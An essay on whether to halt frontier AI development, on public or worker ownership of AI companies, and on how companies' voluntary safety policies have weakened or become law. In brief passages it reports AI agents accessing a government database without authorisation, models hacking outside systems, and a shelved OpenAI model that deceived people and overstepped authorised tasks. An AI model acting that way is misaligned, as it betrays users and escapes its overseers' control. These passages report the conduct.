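A halt would not require people to give up the AI they already use. In *Stop!*, an appeal to everyone building frontier AI, Ralston (2026) accepts that a halt may cause short-term economic pain, but argues that companies have only begun to deliver the benefits of today's models and could still develop specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. A halt would then mostly hurt investors and people waiting for discoveries that only a more general system could make. Some of those people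 are ill, and new specialised systems may not arrive in time to help them.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander objects to people who would give up the fallback for a tiny improvement in the odds of a global pause, or for none. He says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought such a pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alerted the public, they rightly put more effort into Plan A, but he thinks they have now gone too far. Some newcomers have never heard that Plan C was a serious option, and others suspect it is a plot to speed up AI.

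Alexander fears that if the most careful company stops and nobody follows, the lead will pass to one that doesn't want to hold back. A careful company with a six-month lead could have spent those months studying models just short of superintelligence, and he thinks access to such models is the reason to wait until the last moment to stop. He concedes that this plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world can't agree on a pause in time.

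Decker adds an economic reason. Safety measures take time and money, and a company can spend both only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, the ones behind would catch up, and closer competition would push every company towards riskier strategies.

These objections are much stronger against an unconditional stop than against a conditional pause. Irving says that Alexander is attacking a strawman, and that Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's version of a pause, the company moves its researchers to other work, such as alignment, and loses only part of its lead if nobody else joins.

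Mowshowitz defends even the blunter calls to stop. He agrees that an extreme campaign could damage the fallback plan, but argues that many of the same actions help both plans. He thinks people who quit frontier companies and raise the alarm obviously help. He also says the practical differences between Alexander and his opponents are smaller than they look, since both sides want a global pause.

They differ most in the case of employees. A company can pause in January and resume in March, but if a safety researcher resigns in protest, someone less careful may have the job by March. Irving's condition is hard to apply to one person's career, so Alexander's warning about losing influence is strongest there. The warning is weaker for a researcher who mainly makes models more capable, because their leaving also slows the company down.

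### When is a pause worth the lost lead?

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of its rivals and pauses for two. If nobody joins, it resumes with a lead of four months. Let N be the chance of a good outcome without the pause, J the chance if others join, L the loss from pausing alone, and p the chance that the pause brings the others in. The pause is worthwhile if:

p × J + (1 − p) × (N − L) > N

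which means that p must be greater than L / (J − N + L).

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines roughly an 80 per cent chance of things going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if someone else in the race does. On these odds, Anthropic's lead adds 20 percentage points. If that gain is spread evenly over six months, a failed two-month pause lowers the chance by about 6.7 points. A further assumption is that a shared pause would lead to a longer agreement and raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent.

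6.7 / (90 − 80 + 6.7) = 0.40

The company should pause only if it thinks others are at least 40 per cent likely to follow. An unconditional stop would put the full 20 points at risk, so the chance of others following would need to be at least 67 per cent. Using his own numbers, Dearnaley also concludes that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet.

The answer depends heavily on the value of the lead. In the table, the first two chances stay at 80 and 90 per cent.

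| Value of the six-month lead | Chance of others joining that justifies a two-month pause | Chance that justifies an unconditional stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9% | 23% |
| 6 points | 17% | 38% |
| 20 points | 40% | 67% |
| 30 points | 50% | 75% |

Someone who thinks alignment is unsolved would change the other numbers too. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent if the careful company leads, 7 per cent if it doesn't, and 50 per cent if everyone stops. A two-month pause is then worthwhile if it has at least a 2 per cent chance of bringing the others in, and an unconditional stop is worthwhile if it has at least a 7 per cent chance. Alexander and his critics could therefore disagree about whether to stop even if they had the same view of how rivals would behave.

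The example probably overstates the downside of a conditional pause, because it ignores the work done in those two months. If the staff who moved to alignment raised the chance of success by 4 percentage points, the first break-even figure would fall from 40 to 21 per cent. Based on Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay, a company that stopped only pretraining might lose just a few days of its lead, and the figure would then be about 4 per cent. But rivals would have less reason to follow a company that gave up so little, so p would fall as well.

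The example also assumes a comfortable lead. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company two months ahead would lose its whole lead in a two-month pause, along with much of the influence over rivals that he values.

### A halt through the courts

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

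The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. The article appeared the day after the filing, when no court had ruled and no company had responded.

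In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs take much of their evidence from AI companies. They quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in a document it filed before selling shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. To show that harm has already begun, they list cases in which AI agents acted without human control. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

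A court order would solve part of the problem that worries Alexander. It would bind five leading American developers at once, so none of them could take the lead from another by refusing to stop, but it would not bind developers in China. The plaintiffs also have to win under a consumer protection statute that requires private parties to show they have lost money or property, and a judge may well think a decision of this size belongs to legislators. The suit could also discourage executives from giving warnings, since their warnings could be used as evidence against them.

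### How close this is to Luxemburg

The people calling for a halt don't present themselves as Luxemburg's heirs, so the comparison is an interpretation. Lifland comes closest to her position on reform. He supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but doesn't think they can replace a pause. Luxemburg likewise supported factory laws but refused to treat them as the goal.

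A halt would be a sudden break rather than a gradual reform, but its supporters, including the nonprofits in San Francisco, mostly ask existing governments and courts to act. Working through existing institutions was Bernstein's approach. Luxemburg expected the existing state to side with the owners and wanted workers to take power themselves.

Advocates of a halt may have a better chance of succeeding than socialists had, because frontier AI training is a much narrower target than wage labour, which Luxemburg thought no parliament could repeal. Only a few companies do this training, with chips from a few factories, and governments have banned specific kinds of research before, such as human cloning.

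Luxemburg's warning that unions had to keep winning the same gains applies more directly. If a halt didn't change who owned the companies, they would still have investors who wanted a return, and so strong reason to lobby for a restart. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. The hardwired version would slow a restart by removing the training chips, but the companies would still have the money to order more.

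## The case for changing who owns AI companies, and how their ownership differs

A halt would leave AI companies with the same investors, who would want the work to restart. Some writers, most of them on the left, conclude that ownership is the real problem. They argue that companies take risks with AI because investors expect profits, and that safety rules will weaken as long as those investors are in charge.

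### Whether investors make AI less safe

OpenAI and Anthropic are the main evidence for this view. Their founders feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that market incentives then co-opted each company in turn.

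Their account of the business suggests how this happens. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so the company has little time to earn its money back. Every extra week of testing uses up some of that time. A safety rule therefore costs a company money every year, which gives it a lasting reason to lobby against the rule, while the public may pay attention only after an accident.

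But OpenAI's history also suggests that the race to build larger models could cause these compromises. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computers it wanted. It was already trying to build larger models before it had investors to please. A new owner who wanted to win the same race might make the same compromises.

Public ownership has a mixed safety record in other industries. Deaths in British coal mines fell in the decades after Labour nationalised the industry. But in 1966 a heap of the National Coal Board's mining waste slid onto the village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, whose operator, like the Coal Board, had production targets despite having no shareholders.

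### Who should own them instead

Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if stock market investors abandon them. The companies' researchers would work in national laboratories that answered to Congress, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Since investors would already have left, a takeover could not scare them away. But a crash that bankrupted the leading companies would also slow frontier development, and public money might then revive the race. To avoid this, Schneier and Sanders would have the laboratories make useful AI and stop trying to replace humans. That would work only if Congress agreed.

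In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalizing them without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. That is a strong reason to take AI away from oligarchs but a weaker reason to give it to a government, since governments that have such weapons usually keep them.

The economist Peter Dorman prefers purpose trusts, which hold a company to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), he presents them as a more pluralistic form of social ownership, because different trusts could pursue different aims. The trusts could also race one another unless something bound them all.

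Other writers on the left focus on power rather than share ownership. Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* divides the AI debate into worriers, accelerationists and critics, and adds a fourth group, the reformers, to which he belongs. According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), reformers trace both present harms and possible catastrophes to "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". Lovely describes artificial general intelligence as a machine that produces labour itself. If he is right, workers have the most bargaining power now, while companies still need them.

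Leigh Phillips wants socialists to stop dismissing warnings about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that helps the industry by exaggerating its power. A caption in his Jacobin essay, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), raises the question of how "labor power and state regulation can form a pincer movement" against the dangers. Unions would press the companies from below and governments from above. This would not require taking over the companies, although strong unions might later demand that.

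Some socialists oppose nationalisation. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that investors pay for AI to cheapen skilled work, and that moving half the shares to a public fund would not change this. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* similarly complains that socialists in general treat technology as "a neutral kit to be dropped into better institutions". The economist Cecilia Rikap, whose view is summarised in Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), objects that ownership is not the same as control, and that American nationalisation would be unfair to the rest of the world, whose data also trained the models.

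*AI Socialism* (Chapman, 2026) describes the revolutionary position of the writer Zhao Levi, whose *Anti-AI Manifesto* treats resistance to the AI industry and to capitalism as one struggle. Levi wants everyone to own AI's productive capacity and doubts that incremental reform or an alliance with established AI safety groups would be enough.

### What Sanders has proposed in law

The most detailed legislative proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill he published in June 2026 that would give a public fund half of each large AI company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that these companies built their models from humanity's books, code and conversations, so the public should share the wealth and have a say in how the companies use the models.

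The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in newly created shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares, but these would represent only half of the company. A company like Google would also have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else.

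A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could come from one party. The directors could put public safety and workers' welfare above profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the public could block a decision but not pass one alone.

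For AI safety, the main attraction of a common owner is that it could make rival companies slow down together, but the bill might prevent this. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate their competitive conduct. If the fund's directors delayed new models at OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, a lawyer could argue that this was coordination. American Action Forum fears such coordination and doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since all the directors would have the same goals. Someone who wants the companies to slow down together would worry instead that the ban would be effective.

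The fund could also make the public dependent on AI companies' success. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's market value each year on payments to citizens and on services such as health care. If the fund's shares were worth $1 trillion, that would be $50 billion a year, or about $150 for each American. A halt that halved the share price would also halve the amount Congress could spend. Because the bill bars payments that require selling shares, the cash would have to come largely from dividends, which companies that are losing money rarely pay.

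Fortune (2026) called public stakes in loss-making AI companies "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism applies more to deals in which the government buys shares than to Sanders's bill, which would take the shares without payment and bar the fund from rescuing insolvent companies.

Columbia Gorge News reported that the bill had no number, committee or cosponsors in the days after its release. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. But milder versions of the idea have support well beyond the left. President Trump's administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman wants a public fund to spread the gains from AI and that Dario Amodei is open to similar arrangements.

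Sanders wants to restrict AI research as well as change who owns AI companies. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety regime, as Phillips recounts. California has moved more cautiously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in May 2026 telling the state to explore worker ownership, according to ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition*.

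### Between reform and revolution

André Gorz developed structural reform because he thought both sides of the socialist dispute had overlooked who carries out a reform. His example in *Strategy for Labor* (1964) was a promise to build 500,000 homes a year. Subsidising private builders would strengthen them, whereas taking over the land and building through a public service would give tenants the same homes and weaken the landowners. Gorz expected owners to resist the second kind of reform, so he wanted each gain to prepare people for the next fight.

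By this test, the commission's votes and board seats would be a structural reform, because outsiders would gain knowledge and a veto. The annual payments might have the opposite effect, because they would give voters a reason to protect AI companies' profits.

Half a century later, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright took up the same problem in *How to Be an Anticapitalist in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), which describes five strategies. Revolutionaries try to smash capitalism. Democratic socialists try to dismantle it by gradually moving firms into public or worker ownership, and social democrats tame it with regulation and welfare. Unions and protesters resist it without trying to govern, while people who join cooperatives or communes try to escape it. Wright thought smashing capitalism had not produced the free and equal societies revolutionaries wanted. He hoped the other four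 strategies together could erode capitalism until it became less important than other ways of organising the economy.

These strategies have rough equivalents in AI, although Wright did not make the comparison himself. Safety laws tame the companies, protests resist them, and a public share fund could dismantle private ownership. But erosion depends on better institutions growing alongside the old ones. A cooperative bakery helps its workers even if every other bakery is capitalist, but a careful public AI laboratory would not protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by a careless private one.

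### The Swedish wage-earner funds

Sweden came closest to dismantling private ownership through ordinary legislation. It is the only country that has set up collective ownership funds under workers' control, according to *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*.

The idea came from a problem created by the unions' success in bargaining for the same pay for the same work at every firm, however profitable. Workers at the most profitable firms asked for less than they could have won, and the shareholders kept the difference. In *Employee Investment Funds* (1978), the union economist Rudolf Meidner considered other remedies, including a higher corporation tax, but wanted to change who owned the shares.

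Meidner and his colleagues Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond presented their plan on 27 August 1975, a date commemorated in Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025). Each year companies would give new voting shares worth 20 per cent of their profits to funds that workers owned collectively. No cash would leave the company, so it could still invest the profits. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's $8 Trillion Question* explains that local workers' representatives would vote the shares at first, and boards appointed by the national unions would take over once the holdings became large.

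The speed of the transfer depended on profits. Suppose a company's yearly profit is 10 per cent of its equity, the total value of its shares. A fifth of that profit is 2 per cent of equity, so the number of shares grows by about 2 per cent a year and the fund gets all the new ones. After t years the original owners hold 1/1.02^t of the company, and the fund has the rest:

fund's share = 1 − 1.02^(−t)

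The fund gains a majority after about 35 years, when 1.02^t passes 2. If profit is 20 per cent of equity, the number of shares grows by 4 per cent a year and the fund gains a majority after about 18 years.

| Yearly profit as a share of equity | Fund's share after 10 years | Fund's share after 20 years | Years to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% | 70 |
| 10% | 18% | 33% | 35 |
| 20% | 32% | 54% | 18 |

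OnLabor cites a projection that workers at Volvo would have working control after five years and a majority within twenty. Reaching a majority in twenty years would require annual profits of about 18 per cent of equity. At that rate the workers' fund would own only about 16 per cent of Volvo after five years, so the projected working control must have depended on the other shareholders being too scattered to outvote it.

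The main union confederation adopted the plan in 1976. The Social Democrats lost that year's election after more than four decades in power, although nuclear energy also divided voters. Business owners campaigned against the funds for years, and in October 1983 about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm to oppose them.

The Social Democrats had returned to office by then and passed a much weaker law that year. It created five funds, which used money from taxes on profits and payrolls to buy shares on the stock market. According to *Employee funds*, no fund could buy enough shares to reach 8 per cent of a listed company's votes, and the funds received no new money after 1990. During the parliamentary debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds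 generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over companies. The centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished the funds, and much of the money went to research foundations.

Red Flag's *Sweden's 'radical' Meidner plan was a defeat of the workers* rejects the common view on the left that the plan was sound and the Social Democrats were timid. It blames Meidner for assuming that workers' interests could fit with the pursuit of profit. The length of the transfer may have been a simpler problem. Sweden then held elections every three years, so a 35-year transfer of ownership would have had to survive about eleven. Owners could see from the start that they would lose control, while workers would have to wait decades to gain it. A faster transfer would have given opponents less time to reverse it but investors more reason to leave.

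### Who controls the AI companies

Anyone planning to take over AI companies would face a wider variety of owners than Meidner did. The table lists who owns some leading developers and who has the most formal power over them.

| Developer | Owners | Who has the most formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, investors including Amazon and Google, and public shareholders since November 2026 | A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board |
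| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27% at the restructuring of October 2025), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), staff and other investors | The foundation, which appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a public company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, who have about half of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta | Public shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes |
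| DeepSeek | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang |
| Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models | Public shareholders | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most of the board |

The Chinese state owns little of DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it has great power over both. Developers must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. State bodies also hold small stakes in parts of some technology companies, and these stakes carry special rights. This supports Rikap's point that control does not depend on owning most of the shares.

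Anthropic and OpenAI already have unusual owners because their founders worried about investors. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation partly answer the socialist argument, but nobody knows how well they would hold up in a serious conflict. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff.

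### Applying Meidner's plan to AI

A fund that depended on profits would receive little from a frontier AI company. Meidner's formula would give workers nothing for any year their company made a loss, and in June 2026 Fortune described leading AI companies as burning tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic was a partial exception, on course for its first profitable quarter, but its profits looked fragile.

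Even a profitable AI company might pass to the fund very slowly, because investors pay so much for its expected growth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion earns $20 billion a year. A fifth of that profit is 0.4 per cent of its equity, so the fund would need about 174 years to gain a majority. Sanders's bill avoids both problems by counting receipts instead of profits and taking half the shares at once.

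The bill would still have to deal with the companies' need for money. A Swedish manufacturer could pay for much of its investment out of profits, but a frontier company that makes a loss has to keep raising money to train its next model. Przeworski's point about governments' dependence on private investment therefore applies especially strongly to such a company.

Under the bill, a company that sold new shares to investors would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half, and the company raises $20 billion by selling shares. Of the resulting $220 billion, the fund owns $110 billion and the new investors own $20 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $90 billion, down from $100 billion. They lose a dollar for every two dollars the company raises this way, so they would press it to borrow instead or to spend less. Spending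 less might slow the race in the United States, but it would not slow Chinese developers.

Meidner's plan also relied on workers who had little wealth and belonged to large unions. Frontier companies employ thousands of people, compared with the millions in Sweden's unions, and many of these employees own shares, so they gain from fast growth both as employees and as shareholders. If they controlled a fund at their company, they might want to move faster than outside investors do. The people with the most to lose from unsafe AI don't work at these companies. Jacobin suggests that workers whose jobs are threatened by AI may be the largest group with a stake in the technology, and a fund meant to restrain the companies would have to represent people like them.

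Nationalising a frontier AI company is also harder than nationalising a coal seam, because the government would get the company's computers and models but its researchers could leave. Schneier and Sanders want to bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Some would join rivals, which is a reason to take over every frontier company in a country or none of them.

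### Whether a government would race harder

The most serious objection to a takeover is that it could put the most powerful AI systems in the hands of a government that wants them even more than investors do. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the government continued the project, though it had no shareholders to satisfy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience.

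People with very different politics share this worry. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes government control in principle and says calls for it accompany every major technological revolution. Jacobin supports public ownership but warns that nationalisation alone would deepen the harms of AI under the Trump administration. A private company has much more freedom to refuse a government's request than a state laboratory would. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

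The safeguards in Sanders's bill may not be strong enough. The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents wide power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so a president might be able to remove a commissioner who blocked a model he wanted. The replacement would still have to come from a congressional list and win the Senate's approval.

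Supporters of a takeover can reply that governments already greatly influence AI companies by buying their products and through their power over exports. On this view, the public would gain from turning this informal influence into formal powers that it could see and contest. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook such civic benefits. The argument is stronger for a commission that must publish its votes than for a secret national project.

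A second reply is that only governments can negotiate a slowdown with China, and that a government could keep its promises more easily if it owned the laboratories. Ownership would help a government give orders, but inspection does not require government ownership, since international inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The best answer may be to give the public a veto over AI companies without letting the government command them. A body with half the votes could stop a dangerous training run but could not order one against the other owners' wishes. A government that wanted to race, though, could leave the veto unused. The companies would then be about as free as they are now, and the government, owning half of each, would have a financial reason to let them continue.

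## Whether small safety gains last

Bernstein expected reforms to build on one another, and Luxemburg expected competition to keep undoing them. AI companies have been writing safety rules for themselves since September 2023, which gives about three years of evidence. Some of the rules have become law, but Anthropic has dropped the best known one, its promise to pause.

### Four ways rules change

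Governments rarely repeal a popular reform outright, so scholars of the welfare state look for less visible changes. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several kinds in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and Thelen and James Mahoney later settled on four in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010).

Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones. In 2001 Germany trimmed its state pension and introduced subsidies for private pensions alongside it. In AI, California has added legal duties on top of the safety policies that companies had already written. New rules can support the old ones or slowly draw people away from them.

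Drift happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. The US federal minimum wage was still $7.25 an hour in 2025, the same as in 2009, although prices had risen by about half. Anthropic's tests for dangerous biological knowledge have drifted too. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

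Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. Dutch employers and unions used disability insurance in the 1970s and 1980s to retire workers they no longer needed. Anthropic has done something similar with risk assessment. Under its early policy, Anthropic had a reason to stop if it found that a model's risks were too high. Now it can publish a report in which it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

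Displacement happens when one set of rules replaces another. In 1996 the US Congress ended the 1935 federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families with children and gave the states fixed grants instead. Anthropic likewise replaced its promise to pause with a list of public goals that it does not treat as binding.

Mahoney and Thelen thought two features of a rule predict how it will change: how easily people can block a revision, and how much room its wording leaves for interpretation.

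| | Wording leaves little room | Wording leaves a lot of room |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions are easy to block | Layering | Drift |
| Revisions are hard to block | Displacement | Conversion |

A company can revise its own safety policy whenever its leaders agree, so the theory predicts that companies will replace or repurpose their policies. A law is harder to revise, so its opponents are more likely to leave the text alone and let it become outdated as technology changes. The law can then stay in force for years while protecting people less and less.

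### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy from conditional promises. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

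The promise always had an exception. In version 1.0, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. From version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. It said it would then press the US government to regulate.

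Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, added thresholds for more dangerous weapons capabilities and for automated research. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. This version narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards on the opening page of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

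Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own account, Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

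Anthropic still promises to keep its Level 3 safeguards whatever its rivals do. It also used to promise protection against theft by foreign governments, but now only recommends this to the whole industry. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will adopt stronger measures of this kind if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also moved a threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, Anthropic had to argue publicly that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic no longer promises to make the public argument even when a model reaches that threshold, although it recommends that the industry do so.

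Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the plan from version 3.0, which includes recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of goals and regular risk reports.

People who had relied on the promise felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. One reader commented on the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless.

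Williams and Freund defend the change with reservations. They argue that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had honoured the promise, and would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding if it had used the exception. They think openly dropping the promise was better than either, and they had never thought a pause was likely. But they accept that the promise made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a report admitting high risk will attract much less attention than a broken promise.

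Luxemburg made a similar point about cooperatives, which she said competition forced to behave like the firms around them, although Anthropic did not draw the parallel. The promise lasted 29 months and never led to a pause before Anthropic withdrew it.

Bernstein would have pointed to the gains that survived. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. The Level 3 safeguards remain in place, and Anthropic says they were affordable. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that work better at about the same cost.

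The non-binding goals have had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, about three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its weapons safeguards. This was useful, but building it did not require Anthropic to give up a product or slow its research.

Anthropic then slowed down without the promise. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that the company activated part of its policy just before its stock market launch in November. Later that month it announced the six-week delay to its next training run and a pause in releasing advanced models. The old promise is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders are willing to do. But the slowdown was voluntary, so they are free to end it.

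### OpenAI's framework and the model it shelved

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risks, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing any model rated critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the ratings to two, high and critical, and stopped tracking the risk that models might manipulate people's opinions. It also said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, after publicly acknowledging the change and checking that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

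This was six months after Anthropic widened its own exception. The companies may have reached the idea separately, since they faced the same competition. Amodei hopes companies will copy one another's safeguards, but they can copy exceptions just as easily. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now cite Anthropic when they weaken their promises, without adopting its risk reports.

The best evidence that a company's own safety process can stop a release came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

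OpenAI gave up a finished product while its rivals kept selling theirs, and no law required it to. Luxemburg's theory doesn't predict that. But the sacrifice was fairly small, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. Jensen Huang said at the White House on 29 September that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", and he is largely right about faults that customers notice. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that put other people at risk.

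OpenAI did not always listen to its safety staff. Basu describes a *New York Times* report, published the day after the news about GPT-6.1, that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those failures earlier in the year may have made the executives more cautious about the next model, which would partly explain why the safety process worked in September.

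### What became law

Several governments have turned the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A practice that one company tried in 2023 now binds its competitors, which is the kind of accumulation Bernstein expected.

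California's legislators first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue.

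SB 53 binds a company to rules the company writes itself. The company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and California could not make it keep the promise. Anthropic had in any case put its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

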